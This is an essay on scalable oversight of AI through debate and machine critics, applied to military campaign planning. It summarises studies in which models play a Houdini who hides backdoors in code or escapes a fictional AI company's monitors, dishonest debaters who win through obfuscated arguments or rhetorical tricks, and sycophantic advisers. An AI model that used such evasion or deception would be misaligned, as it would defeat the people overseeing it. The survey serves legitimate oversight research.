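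Sometimes no expert understands the whole problem, but each can rule out answers in their own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses these partial judgements to supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to split. An engineer who doesn't know which of four plans is best may still know that one relies on a bridge that will collapse. Such judgements can eliminate bad plans, but there may be several plans that no expert can rule out and that differ greatly in how likely they are to work.

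### Training a critic

Developers can train a critic by planting errors in sound work and rewarding it for finding them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that model-written criticism has helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although critics sometimes invent problems.

Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models became better critics, but that their own work also became harder to criticise. A stronger planner therefore makes a stronger critic possible, but its plans are also harder to criticise. Which effect is larger may depend on the task.

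### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Researchers who tested debate with human debaters and judges found a way to cheat that they could not prevent. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, calls it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often make an argument that contains a fatal error but is so long and complex that the error is very hard to find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers as an example. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. Quick tests can prove that a number is not prime without revealing what divides it, so Bob knows she is wrong. Alice splits her claim into a thousand smaller ones, each stating that no number in a certain range divides hers. If only one of them is false, Bob has to find it, which could take impractically long. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim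 and lose. Alice may not know which claim is false either.

The judge then sees a detailed case from one adviser and an objection that the other cannot support. The same thing could happen with a campaign plan even if neither adviser is dishonest. The plan might rest on 500 estimates of travel times, stocks and enemy reactions. A critic that had processed many similar plans might correctly predict that this one would run late but be unable to identify which estimates were wrong.

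Breaking the argument into ever smaller steps may not help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI system's own reasoning is short, a version that people could check may be too long for the system to write out. A judge also can't safely rely on the reasoning that a model does write down, because findings from 2026 suggest that it is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model does.

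In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) replied with a version of debate in which Bob no longer has to find the false part. Alice, the prover, splits her claim as before, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. Alice can then challenge one of his estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she has no good way to show which estimate is wrong, so Bob's doubts about the whole claim stand.

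Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps and fails if any step fails. If Bob gives each step a 99 percent chance of success, the whole plan has only about a 37 percent chance of success. He can therefore cast serious doubt on the plan without saying which step will go wrong.

The reply depends on what *Prover-Estimator Debate* calls a stability assumption, that an argument should not hinge on arbitrarily small changes in the estimated probabilities. The plan with 100 steps comes close to breaking this rule, because raising each step's chance of success from 99 to 99.9 percent would raise the whole plan's chance from 37 to 90 percent. Supporting the higher figure would take records of about 3,000 comparable river crossings, which no army has. When the assumption fails, the protocol still discourages dishonesty, but it may no longer be useful, and a commander might get no clear answer about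 the plan.

All this theory also assumes a competent judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can provide that input.

### Early experiments

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge instead of a human. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels, and with randomly chosen pixels it was right 59.4 percent of the time. They also had an honest player and a liar take turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9 percent of the games when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, but 74.4 percent when the liar could change its answer during the game.

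Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave participants one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, which did not improve their accuracy. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

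Longer debates between skilled people worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote short passages, and the judge decided when to end the debate. Judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did no better with debate than with a single adviser.

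The judges erred for different reasons in the two conditions. In 46 percent of the errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52 percent of the errors with a single human adviser, the adviser had obscured the evidence. More skilful advisers should therefore make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the single-adviser condition. A commander with one machine planner is too, although the planner presumably argues for a bad plan less than half the time.

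*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that AI debaters could help weaker judges who could not see the text the debaters were arguing about. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al.) tested more kinds of task and found that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone when the judge could see the same information as the debaters.

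Some of debate's benefit therefore comes from giving the judge facts he lacks. This is encouraging for the parts of a plan that depend on facts the commander hasn't seen, such as findings from an engineer's survey that never reached him. It is less encouraging for forecasts of enemy behaviour, where the commander and both systems may have read the same intelligence reports and still disagree.

### How success falls as the gap grows

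Most of these experiments compared only a few judges and advisers, so they tell us little about how much stronger an adviser can be before oversight fails. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this by having language models of different abilities play four games against each other. In each game, one side, Houdini, tries to defeat oversight, and the other, the Guard, tries to prevent that.

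They rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players also use. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as Houdini wins half the time. A Guard rated 200 points lower wins about 24 percent of the time, one rated 400 points lower wins 9 percent, and one rated 800 points lower wins 1 percent.

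Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once it had mastered the game. They compared how steeply each side's skill rose, then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the strongest Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the first Guard's.

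| Game | What Houdini does | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers who vote on whom to expel | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a harmful function in a program | Both sides improve, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
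| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly change | 9.4% |

The 51.7 percent for debate is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. On these estimates, a judge who is 400 points behind the debaters learns almost nothing from them. More encouragingly, stronger debaters were no harder to judge and more skilled judges did better, so improving the judge may be more useful than worrying about how persuasive the debaters are. But the experiment used only 20 questions from each of four sets, and on one set the more skilled judges did hardly any better.

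In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers succeeded more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Among the programs that worked, the Guard was no more likely to miss a backdoor written by a stronger model. Backdoors in real software are often spread over several files, which could give stronger attackers a larger advantage.

The wargame is set at a company called OpenMind that is close to building an AI system as capable as people. One model plays the company's AI, which tries to gain trust and escape, and another plays the monitor. Each month, both submit five actions, and a narrator, played by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides what happens and gives each side the information it would have. After five months, the narrator decides whether the AI has escaped. Each pair of models played 50 games.

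The games resemble military planning in that the moves are open-ended and nobody can calculate the result, so the outcome depends on the narrator's view of what is plausible. They do not test whether anyone can recognise a bad military plan. The narrator's view also had quirks. In 12 percent of the games, the person the AI was trying to manipulate was a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot site. A staff that tests plans in AI-run wargames would likewise learn partly about the narrator's habits. The stronger models used much the same strategies as the weaker ones, which may be why they escaped no more often.

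The success rates in the table already include the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, and that model supervises a still stronger one. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time. For Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose as the total gap widened, but the overall success rate still fell.

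The exact percentages deserve little weight. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the data. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they acted deceptively because the researchers told them to. Nobody has rated a military commander on the same scale. The differences between the games are more useful, since they suggest that success in one form of oversight is weak evidence of success in another.

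### People judging recent models

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports that AI debate led people to judge claims about COVID-19 more accurately than a single AI adviser did. When the single adviser argued against the initial view of people who accepted the scientific consensus, their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent.

The largest test so far, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 human participants. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief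 about the subject. Each side then made three statements of up to 100 words.

Reading a debate clearly raised participants' accuracy, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but the questions had two possible answers, so they still did only a little better than guessing. Accuracy with a single adviser did not really change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Each of these groups had fewer than a hundred people, so the nine-point difference between the two final scores could be due to chance.

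Combining several people's answers helped more. When the researchers weighted people's votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. People who were at least 85 percent confident after reading a debate made up only 28 percent of the sample, but three quarters of them were right. A commander might reasonably treat low confidence after a debate as a sign that he needs more evidence.

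In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) examined whether rhetoric could win a debate. They had language models argue over who committed the crime in four detective stories, with 369 people as judges. Neither side could invent facts. In most of the debates, they had one side use a trick, such as padding its argument, adding professional jargon, slipping in a logical fallacy or exploiting an early impression. They assigned each trick sometimes to the true side and sometimes to the false side.

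The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14. The study was too small to show which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. But a system trained for months to win could discover better tricks.

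Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other participants. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Because the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, the gap that Liu and colleagues attribute to speaking order may instead reflect a difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories.

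Participants who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for others who gave explanations. This suggests that debates will help a commander most when they lead him to something he can verify. But the physical evidence may not have made participants more accurate, since better judges may simply prefer such evidence.

An adviser can gain influence by lying only some of the time. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) found that an adviser who used disinformation strategically swayed people more than an honest one. Their theory predicts that disinformation helps an adviser who is being ignored. If developers reward a critic for persuading people, it could learn to exaggerate its objections whenever a commander starts to favour the planner.

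### When the judge is also a machine

A commander has no time to read a debate about every plan, so a headquarters might want a smaller, trusted model to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues also tested models as judges, with mixed results. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 percent without the debates to 47.5 percent with them.

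Panels of AI judges did not reliably fix this. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were given different starting beliefs and then deliberated, judges in a correct minority gave up their view more often than mistaken judges adopted the correct one. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did improve during deliberation, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Copies of one model presumably share many faults, so their agreement is weak evidence, as was the agreement between the two Patriot batteries.

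Elasky and colleagues found more specific conditions under which a critic helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, separately agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models they tested and made no difference in the other two.

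In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input said to make the program fail. In the other two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was added, summarising the criticism as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the experiments on automation bias in suggesting that a second machine opinion can make a judge less careful.

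The judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Their acceptance rate for these fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A commander needs the same improvement. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 60 percent of the bad plans, and his review was worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan did at least 5.4 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If a critic helped him catch 70 percent without rejecting more good plans, about 4.6 times would be enough.

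A single criticism gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that rebuttals did help during training, when a judge's verdicts shaped what the other models learned, and helped more when the judge was weaker. Training with a weakened judge and a reply from the first debater led to almost the same final accuracy as training with a normal judge and no reply. Rebuttals may therefore matter more for teaching a critic to be honest than for reviewing a single plan.

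Software could check the answers to these tasks, so the researchers knew who was right. The judge could also test a criticism without solving the whole problem. A commander can do the same with an objection about fuel, but not with one about how the enemy will react.

### What chess adds

Chess requires a harder kind of judgement, but a game still has a final result. A weak player often cannot see why a move is good, because its benefits appear many moves later and depend on the opponent's replies. A campaign plan is hard to judge for the same reasons. Strong chess programs can also analyse the moves afterwards, which gives researchers a reliable way to check the advice.

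Members of the online forum LessWrong used chess to simulate getting advice from untrustworthy AIs. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a player faced the program Komodo 12 with advice from three people. One was honest and the other two were trying to make him lose. Someone outside the game had assigned the roles at random, so the player did not know which adviser was honest.

This setup is harder on the judge than an ordinary debate because the dishonest advisers outnumber the honest one and can support each other's claims. The player would follow the liars if he counted votes, so he has to compare the advisers' reasons, and he may not understand the most important ones. In another respect, his task is easier than judging a campaign. If an adviser's move loses him a knight three turns later, he learns something about the adviser and has the rest of the game to use it. A commander who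 follows a bad plan may learn the same lesson after he has lost the force. A single game is weak evidence about any method, since the player might trust the right person by luck or lose despite good advice.

In freestyle chess, people play with the help of programs that are stronger than they are. *Playing Chess With the Devil* expresses initial scepticism that a weak human could add anything. One way the person could help was by choosing between moves when two or more programs disagreed. The disagreement also showed which position to examine closely, so the person did not have to study every position in the game.

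Having programs challenge each other can't reveal an error they all share. Irving and colleagues suggested that a novice could judge a Go program's move by having a second copy of the program play against it until the game ended. But two copies of KataGo might both have overlooked the encircled stones that let much weaker players beat it.

A weaker judge can also improve. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a way to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They found positions that illustrated these concepts and showed them to four top grandmasters, all of whom got better at solving such positions. Human experts could therefore learn some of the ideas behind superhuman play once someone had found good examples.

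Four players are a small sample, and practice with similar positions may explain part of their improvement. They were also among the best players in the world, so the result may not apply to an officer who is an average planner. The researchers could rely on AlphaZero's concepts because the program had a strong record over a huge number of games with fixed rules. A machine that plans campaigns has no such record. If it recommends an unfamiliar manoeuvre, officers could study examples until they understand why, but they would still need evidence that the manoeuvre works against a real enemy.

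## Using machine critics and debate in a military headquarters

Staffs already argue about plans before a commander approves them, so a headquarters that adopted machine critics would be adding to an old practice.

### How staffs test plans now

Staffs usually test each course of action by wargaming it. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes the method in US joint doctrine, in which a staff works through cycles of action, reaction and counteraction. One officer states what a unit will do, another, often from the intelligence section, answers as the enemy, and the planners respond. A cycle might show that two units need the same road, or that the artillery will run out of shells before the enemy's second attack.

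Governments use wargames either to teach people or to answer a question, according to War on the Rocks. A staff wargames its plan to find out whether it would survive a competent enemy, so the result depends heavily on the officer who plays that enemy. He often works beside the people who wrote the plan and shares their picture of the battlefield. Some headquarters therefore also have a red team, which can challenge that picture by asking, for example, what evidence there is that the enemy's reserve is where the map shows it.

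A writer for the Modern War Institute argued that people judge their own plans badly because they lack objectivity, and that a computer might help because it does not share the planners' context. But people can ignore a computer's criticism more easily than a boss's, since they can turn the computer off. A headquarters could deal with this by requiring the staff to answer each serious objection in writing before the commander decides.

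### Thunderforge

The Pentagon's most prominent attempt to build machine critics for campaign planners is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, chose Scale AI to lead the project with Anduril and Microsoft. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. The Pentagon wanted software that could draft plans, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). It expected the two commands to use Thunderforge to develop campaigns and allocate resources across a theatre, a level of planning well above that of the DASH trials.

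beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which reproduces part of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes several AI agents that critique a plan from the viewpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners missed. Indo-Pacific Command intended to use Thunderforge in its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), and tested some of its functions in a tabletop exercise that June. Neither account reports how many real weaknesses the agents found, or how many false ones. Bryce Goodman, who led the programme, admitted that a language model might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Anyone with a map would catch that mistake, but many errors in a campaign plan do not show on a map.

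Thunderforge's agents also differ from debaters in that they collaborate, "fusing separate analyses into a more comprehensive view", according to a Scale AI executive. In a debate, the judge would see both cases. If three agents predict that the fuel will last and one does not, a fused summary may play down or omit the doubt. Denzel's team in Japan learned most from machine framings that failed in different places, and fusing them would have hidden the differences. According to the contract announcement, as quoted by MeriTalk, the agents also "refine proposed courses of action", and software built to refine a plan may never recommend abandoning it.

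Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a page promoting an e-book, advertises that the company's agents cut planning time by 36 percent but gives no method. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item on the e-book, an unnamed research organisation found that teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis comes before anyone drafts a course of action, so even a sound result would not support the broader claim. It also would not show that the agents are good critics. Scale AI itself complains in *Agentic Warfare* of "too little comparative evidence" and asks the Pentagon to compare staffs with and without AI tools in every major wargame that uses them.

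*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a small comparison at the US Army's staff college. Using traditional methods, 14 students took about five hours to produce a mission analysis brief, or roughly 70 person-hours. Two students with AI agents took two hours, including an hour to set up the agents, or four person-hours. Weist and Kepley rated the AI brief as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent excluding the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. The AI brief lacked risk assessments because of gaps in the agents' instructions. A critic with a list of required contents would have caught this omission, but a critic working from the same instructions would probably have missed it.

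Other projects mostly write plans or play the enemy. COA-GPT, the river-crossing planner, was part of a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin in July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. George Mason University's NSI Cyber and Tech Center tested whether AI could play a realistic adversary in an Arctic crisis, a use that has received far less attention than decision support (*Playing the Adversary*, 2026). An AI could play the enemy in a staff wargame, but its moves would be only as good as its model of the enemy.

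### Moving a brigade from a quiet river

Suppose a planner recommends moving a brigade from a quiet stretch of river to a sector 120 kilometres away, where the commander expects an attack at 6 a.m. The brigade has 600 vehicles, including 90 tanks, and would leave at sunset, at 8 p.m. One AI system argues for the move and another argues against it. (All the figures are invented.)

According to the supporting system, the last vehicle will arrive at 3:30 a.m. A staff officer can check this with arithmetic. If each of the 600 vehicles takes up 50 metres of road, the column is 30 kilometres long. At 20 kilometres an hour, the first vehicle needs six hours to cover the 120 kilometres, and the last arrives an hour and a half later.

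The opposing system then identifies a canal bridge on the route that can bear only one tank at a time. If each tank needs two minutes to cross, 90 tanks take three hours instead of the 15 minutes they would need in a normal convoy. The vehicles behind them have to wait, so the last one arrives at about 6:15, after the attack has begun. An engineer can confirm the bridge's limit, and the commander needs no special skill to see that the column will be late. The system might also find that the fuel trucks along the route carry 45,000 litres when the column needs 60,000, and a supply officer can check this by inspecting the trucks.

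A machine critic that could read all the planning data might find conflicts that no single officer would see. The data include bridge capacities, timetables and stockpiles, and much of this information is held in incompatible computer systems, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025).

The supporting system can answer the objection about the bridge by having the brigade leave at 7 p.m. The last vehicle then arrives at about 5:15 a.m., but the column spends its first hour in daylight, which weakens the claim that the enemy will not notice it. That claim is much harder to check than the arrival time.

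The debate can still tie part of the forecast to something the commander can observe. The supporting system's argument might be that the enemy's bridging equipment is 80 kilometres behind the river and would take a day and a half to bring forward and assemble, while the brigade could return in 12 hours. The commander can send a drone to check where the equipment is now, leave scouts on the river, and recall the brigade if the equipment moves.

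The rest depends on what the enemy's commander decides. Suppose he will cross only if he notices that the brigade has gone. The two systems give these estimates:

| Estimate | Supporting system | Opposing system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the enemy notices | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that he crosses if he notices | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of a crossing | 5% | 30% |

If a crossing would do five times as much harm as the reinforcement would do good, the move is worthwhile only if the chance of a crossing is below 20 percent. The estimates fall on either side of that threshold, so the commander has to decide which to believe. If the opposing system had estimated 15 percent, he could have gone ahead without settling the dispute. He could also leave dummy vehicles and active radios on the river. If this halved the opposing system's estimate of the chance of detection to 30 percent, its estimate of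 the chance of a crossing would fall to 15 percent.

But none of these percentages comes from a record of what this enemy commander did in similar situations. The judge has learned from the debate which guesses matter and what might improve the odds, but he still has to guess. He also has reason to be cautious about the machines' own guesses. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a senior adviser in Army intelligence, who praised AI for recognising targets but said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". He was describing the tools the Army has, which may lag behind the best available models.

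The factor of five is also a choice. It might include the value of a town behind the river whose people trusted the army to stay. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how, in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. Debaters could point out that moving the brigade would break a promise to the town, but the commander has to decide how much that matters.

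### Two debaters with one database

Debate does not give either system new facts, so two systems that rely on the same wrong database entry will not correct each other. Two systems that had read only the official target database would probably both have classified the school at Minab as a military facility.

The same problem can arise within a team of agents. In the staff college experiment, the agent that assembled the final brief could see only what the other agents had written, not the original orders, so it would have had difficulty noticing anything they had misread.

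The best answer is to give the critic evidence that the planner doesn't have. The planner could use the official database, and the critic could also use recent photographs, public records and reports from units, and ask for a new survey. Such a critic would have had a good chance of exposing the error at Minab, because the evidence existed and the target was not going to move. This makes Minab the strongest case in the operational record for a machine critic. But outside evidence can also be false. An enemy could invent a business listing to protect a headquarters, for example, so someone would have to investigate each discrepancy between the sources.

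### Models that make the same mistakes

Two systems may also share an error because they reason alike. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call widespread dependence on similar systems "algorithmic monoculture". Suppose a planner and a critic would each miss 200 of 1,000 planted flaws. If their mistakes are independent, they will miss about 40 of the same flaws, and the critic will catch the other 160 that the planner missed. If they miss 150 of the same flaws, the critic will catch only 50 of the planner's 200, even though its overall miss rate is unchanged.

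A headquarters can try to keep two models from making the same mistakes by using models from different companies. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Models from different companies may still share mistakes, because companies train them on much of the same text. To measure how often this happens, the army would have to plant flaws in plans and count how many both models miss.

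A headquarters would also have to repeat the test after every change of model. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026) reports that Indo-Pacific Command had relied on Anthropic's Claude and had to speed up its plans to work with other models after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's tools. As of September, the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Kahn, who studies automation bias, told Scientific American she worried that users who had learned Claude's weaknesses might keep looking for them while the new model made different mistakes.

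In 2003, Patriot shot down a Navy F/A-18 after interference gave two batteries the same false missile track. Two different models given that track could also have produced the same error, so using different models would not have been enough to save the aircraft. The crews needed a sensor that the interference did not affect.

### Too little time

The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute at most, so a debate could not have helped them. The crew of the Vincennes had about four minutes. A simple program, with no opponent to debate, could have compared their spoken reports with the radar's altitude readings and warned them within seconds that the airliner was climbing.

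Planning allows more time, but debates take time to read. In the largest experiment with human judges, each side made three statements of up to 100 words. A commander reading 200 words a minute would need three minutes to read a debate of that length, or 15 hours to read one for each of 300 courses of action, without checking any of the claims.

Software could instead run debates on every plan and show the commander only the disagreements that might change his choice. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, so most plans would not need several rounds. But the software could omit an important disagreement, so officers should read a random sample of the other debates in full.

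Staffs can also prepare for urgent decisions. They could debate the brigade's move the day before and agree which signs of an enemy crossing would justify recalling it. If the enemy's bridging equipment then started moving, the officer on duty could recall the brigade without waiting for a new debate.

### Advisers that flatter the commander

Language models often support what their user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned in June 2026 that sycophancy posed a "severe threat" to command decisions, intelligence assessment and wargaming. A commander who has already decided to move the brigade could ask a model for an assessment and get a list of reasons why the river is safe.

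Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) offer the best evidence against this fear in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others talked to one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

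The ordinary chatbot made 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who decided alone. Their accuracy also improved slightly on questions with correct answers. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users allowed for the flattery and still learned something from the facts.

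This suggests that ordinary flattery does less harm than PLA Daily warns, at least in everyday economic choices. The result may not hold in a headquarters, because the participants had no rank to defend and no staff who could see which answer they wanted. An army could also make its planning model more flattering than the commercial models in the experiment by training it on senior officers' ratings.

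Debate offers some protection against flattery because one side has to oppose the plan whatever the commander thinks. He can strengthen that protection by not telling either system which plan he prefers. None of the accidents involved a flattering machine, but on Vincennes, where the crew expected an attack, a system assigned to argue that the aircraft was an airliner could have cited its steady climb, though Rogers might still have fired.

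### An enemy who adapts

An enemy can study the critic as well as the planner. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the US Army and technology companies explored how to lure and manipulate an adversary's AI agents in an April 2026 exercise. Other armies can do the same. An enemy who knew the critic monitored his bridging equipment could leave the old equipment in view and bring up new equipment under cover. The evidence on the quiet river would then support the wrong side of the debate.

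Scale AI has described plans for Thunderforge's agents to run thousands of "physics-based simulations" overnight (Scale AI). These could test fuel use and travel times, but not whether an enemy is bluffing. A better way to check for bluffs is to have a critic, or an experienced officer, look for ways to deceive the other systems. Either could describe what the commander would see if the enemy wanted him to think the river was quiet. The commander could then look for evidence that would be hard to fake, such as fuel deliveries to units that are supposedly resting.

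None of the accidents described earlier tests this well, because no enemy tried to deceive the systems involved. But even on the Vincennes, debaters could not have told from the civilian transponder code alone whether the aircraft was an airliner.

### Secrecy and outside evidence

The critic may lack evidence because some of the evidence is secret. If the quiet river line is part of a deception, only a few officers may know that the enemy believes two brigades are there. A critic without that information might object to a sound plan, or fail to notice that moving the brigade would ruin the deception. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that an October 2026 Pentagon memo described outdated classification procedures as endangering the department's mission and announced that AI would help manage them.

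A critic with access to every file would be more useful, but a leak or break-in would also do much more damage. A headquarters could let the critic see restricted files and tell ordinary planners only that the plan conflicts with something in them, while a cleared officer examines the details. Repeated warnings could still reveal some of what the files contain, so this method would be better reserved for a few important plans than used for every supply schedule.

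Public evidence is easier to use because a military can copy maps, photographs and business directories onto a secret network without revealing its plans to anyone outside. Secrecy therefore need not have prevented a critic from finding the school at Minab. The Tornado case involved a related problem. Headquarters had information that the battery could not get, and a debater inside the battery would have been cut off from it too.

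Secrecy also makes it harder to learn whether critics work. Wood and colleagues note that outside researchers have to rely partly on "educated guesswork" about military AI. An armed force could let cleared outside testers examine failed debates and publish the error rates but not the plans.

### Conditions for a useful procedure

No published experiment has tested debate in a working headquarters. Some of these conditions rest on evidence from accidents or other kinds of work, while others are inferences.

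| Condition | Basis |
|---|---|
| The critic can get evidence that the planner did not use | Evidence: the accidents and Minab show why it matters. That a machine critic would use it well is an inference |
| The dispute ends in a claim that someone can check | Evidence: debate theory, and experiments in which judges tested a critic's claims |
| People have time to check the important claims | Evidence: the shootdowns, and an experiment in which reading AI advice drew attention away from a simulated operation |
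| Officers outline their own answer before reading the machine's | Evidence: this reduced overreliance in experiments, though not in plans for war |
| The debaters do not know which plan the commander prefers | Inference: more sycophancy weakened the benefit of advice in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but they did not test hiding preferences |
| The planner and critic make different mistakes | Inference: the value follows from the arithmetic, but no one has published the overlap for military planners |
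| The commander sees unresolved forecasts and priorities separately from checked facts | Inference: Denzel's experience supports it, but nobody has compared it with a single combined summary |

An army could test most of these conditions by adapting the trials that Scale AI requested. Some staffs would review plans alone, some with one critic, and some with a debate. Some of the plans should be sound, because otherwise a critic that makes officers reject everything would look excellent. If critics raised the share of planted flaws that staffs caught from 60 to 75 percent, the trial would need about 150 flaws per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Fifteen staffs per group, each reviewing ten flawed plans, would be just enough if every review were independent, but the army would need more because some staffs are better than others.
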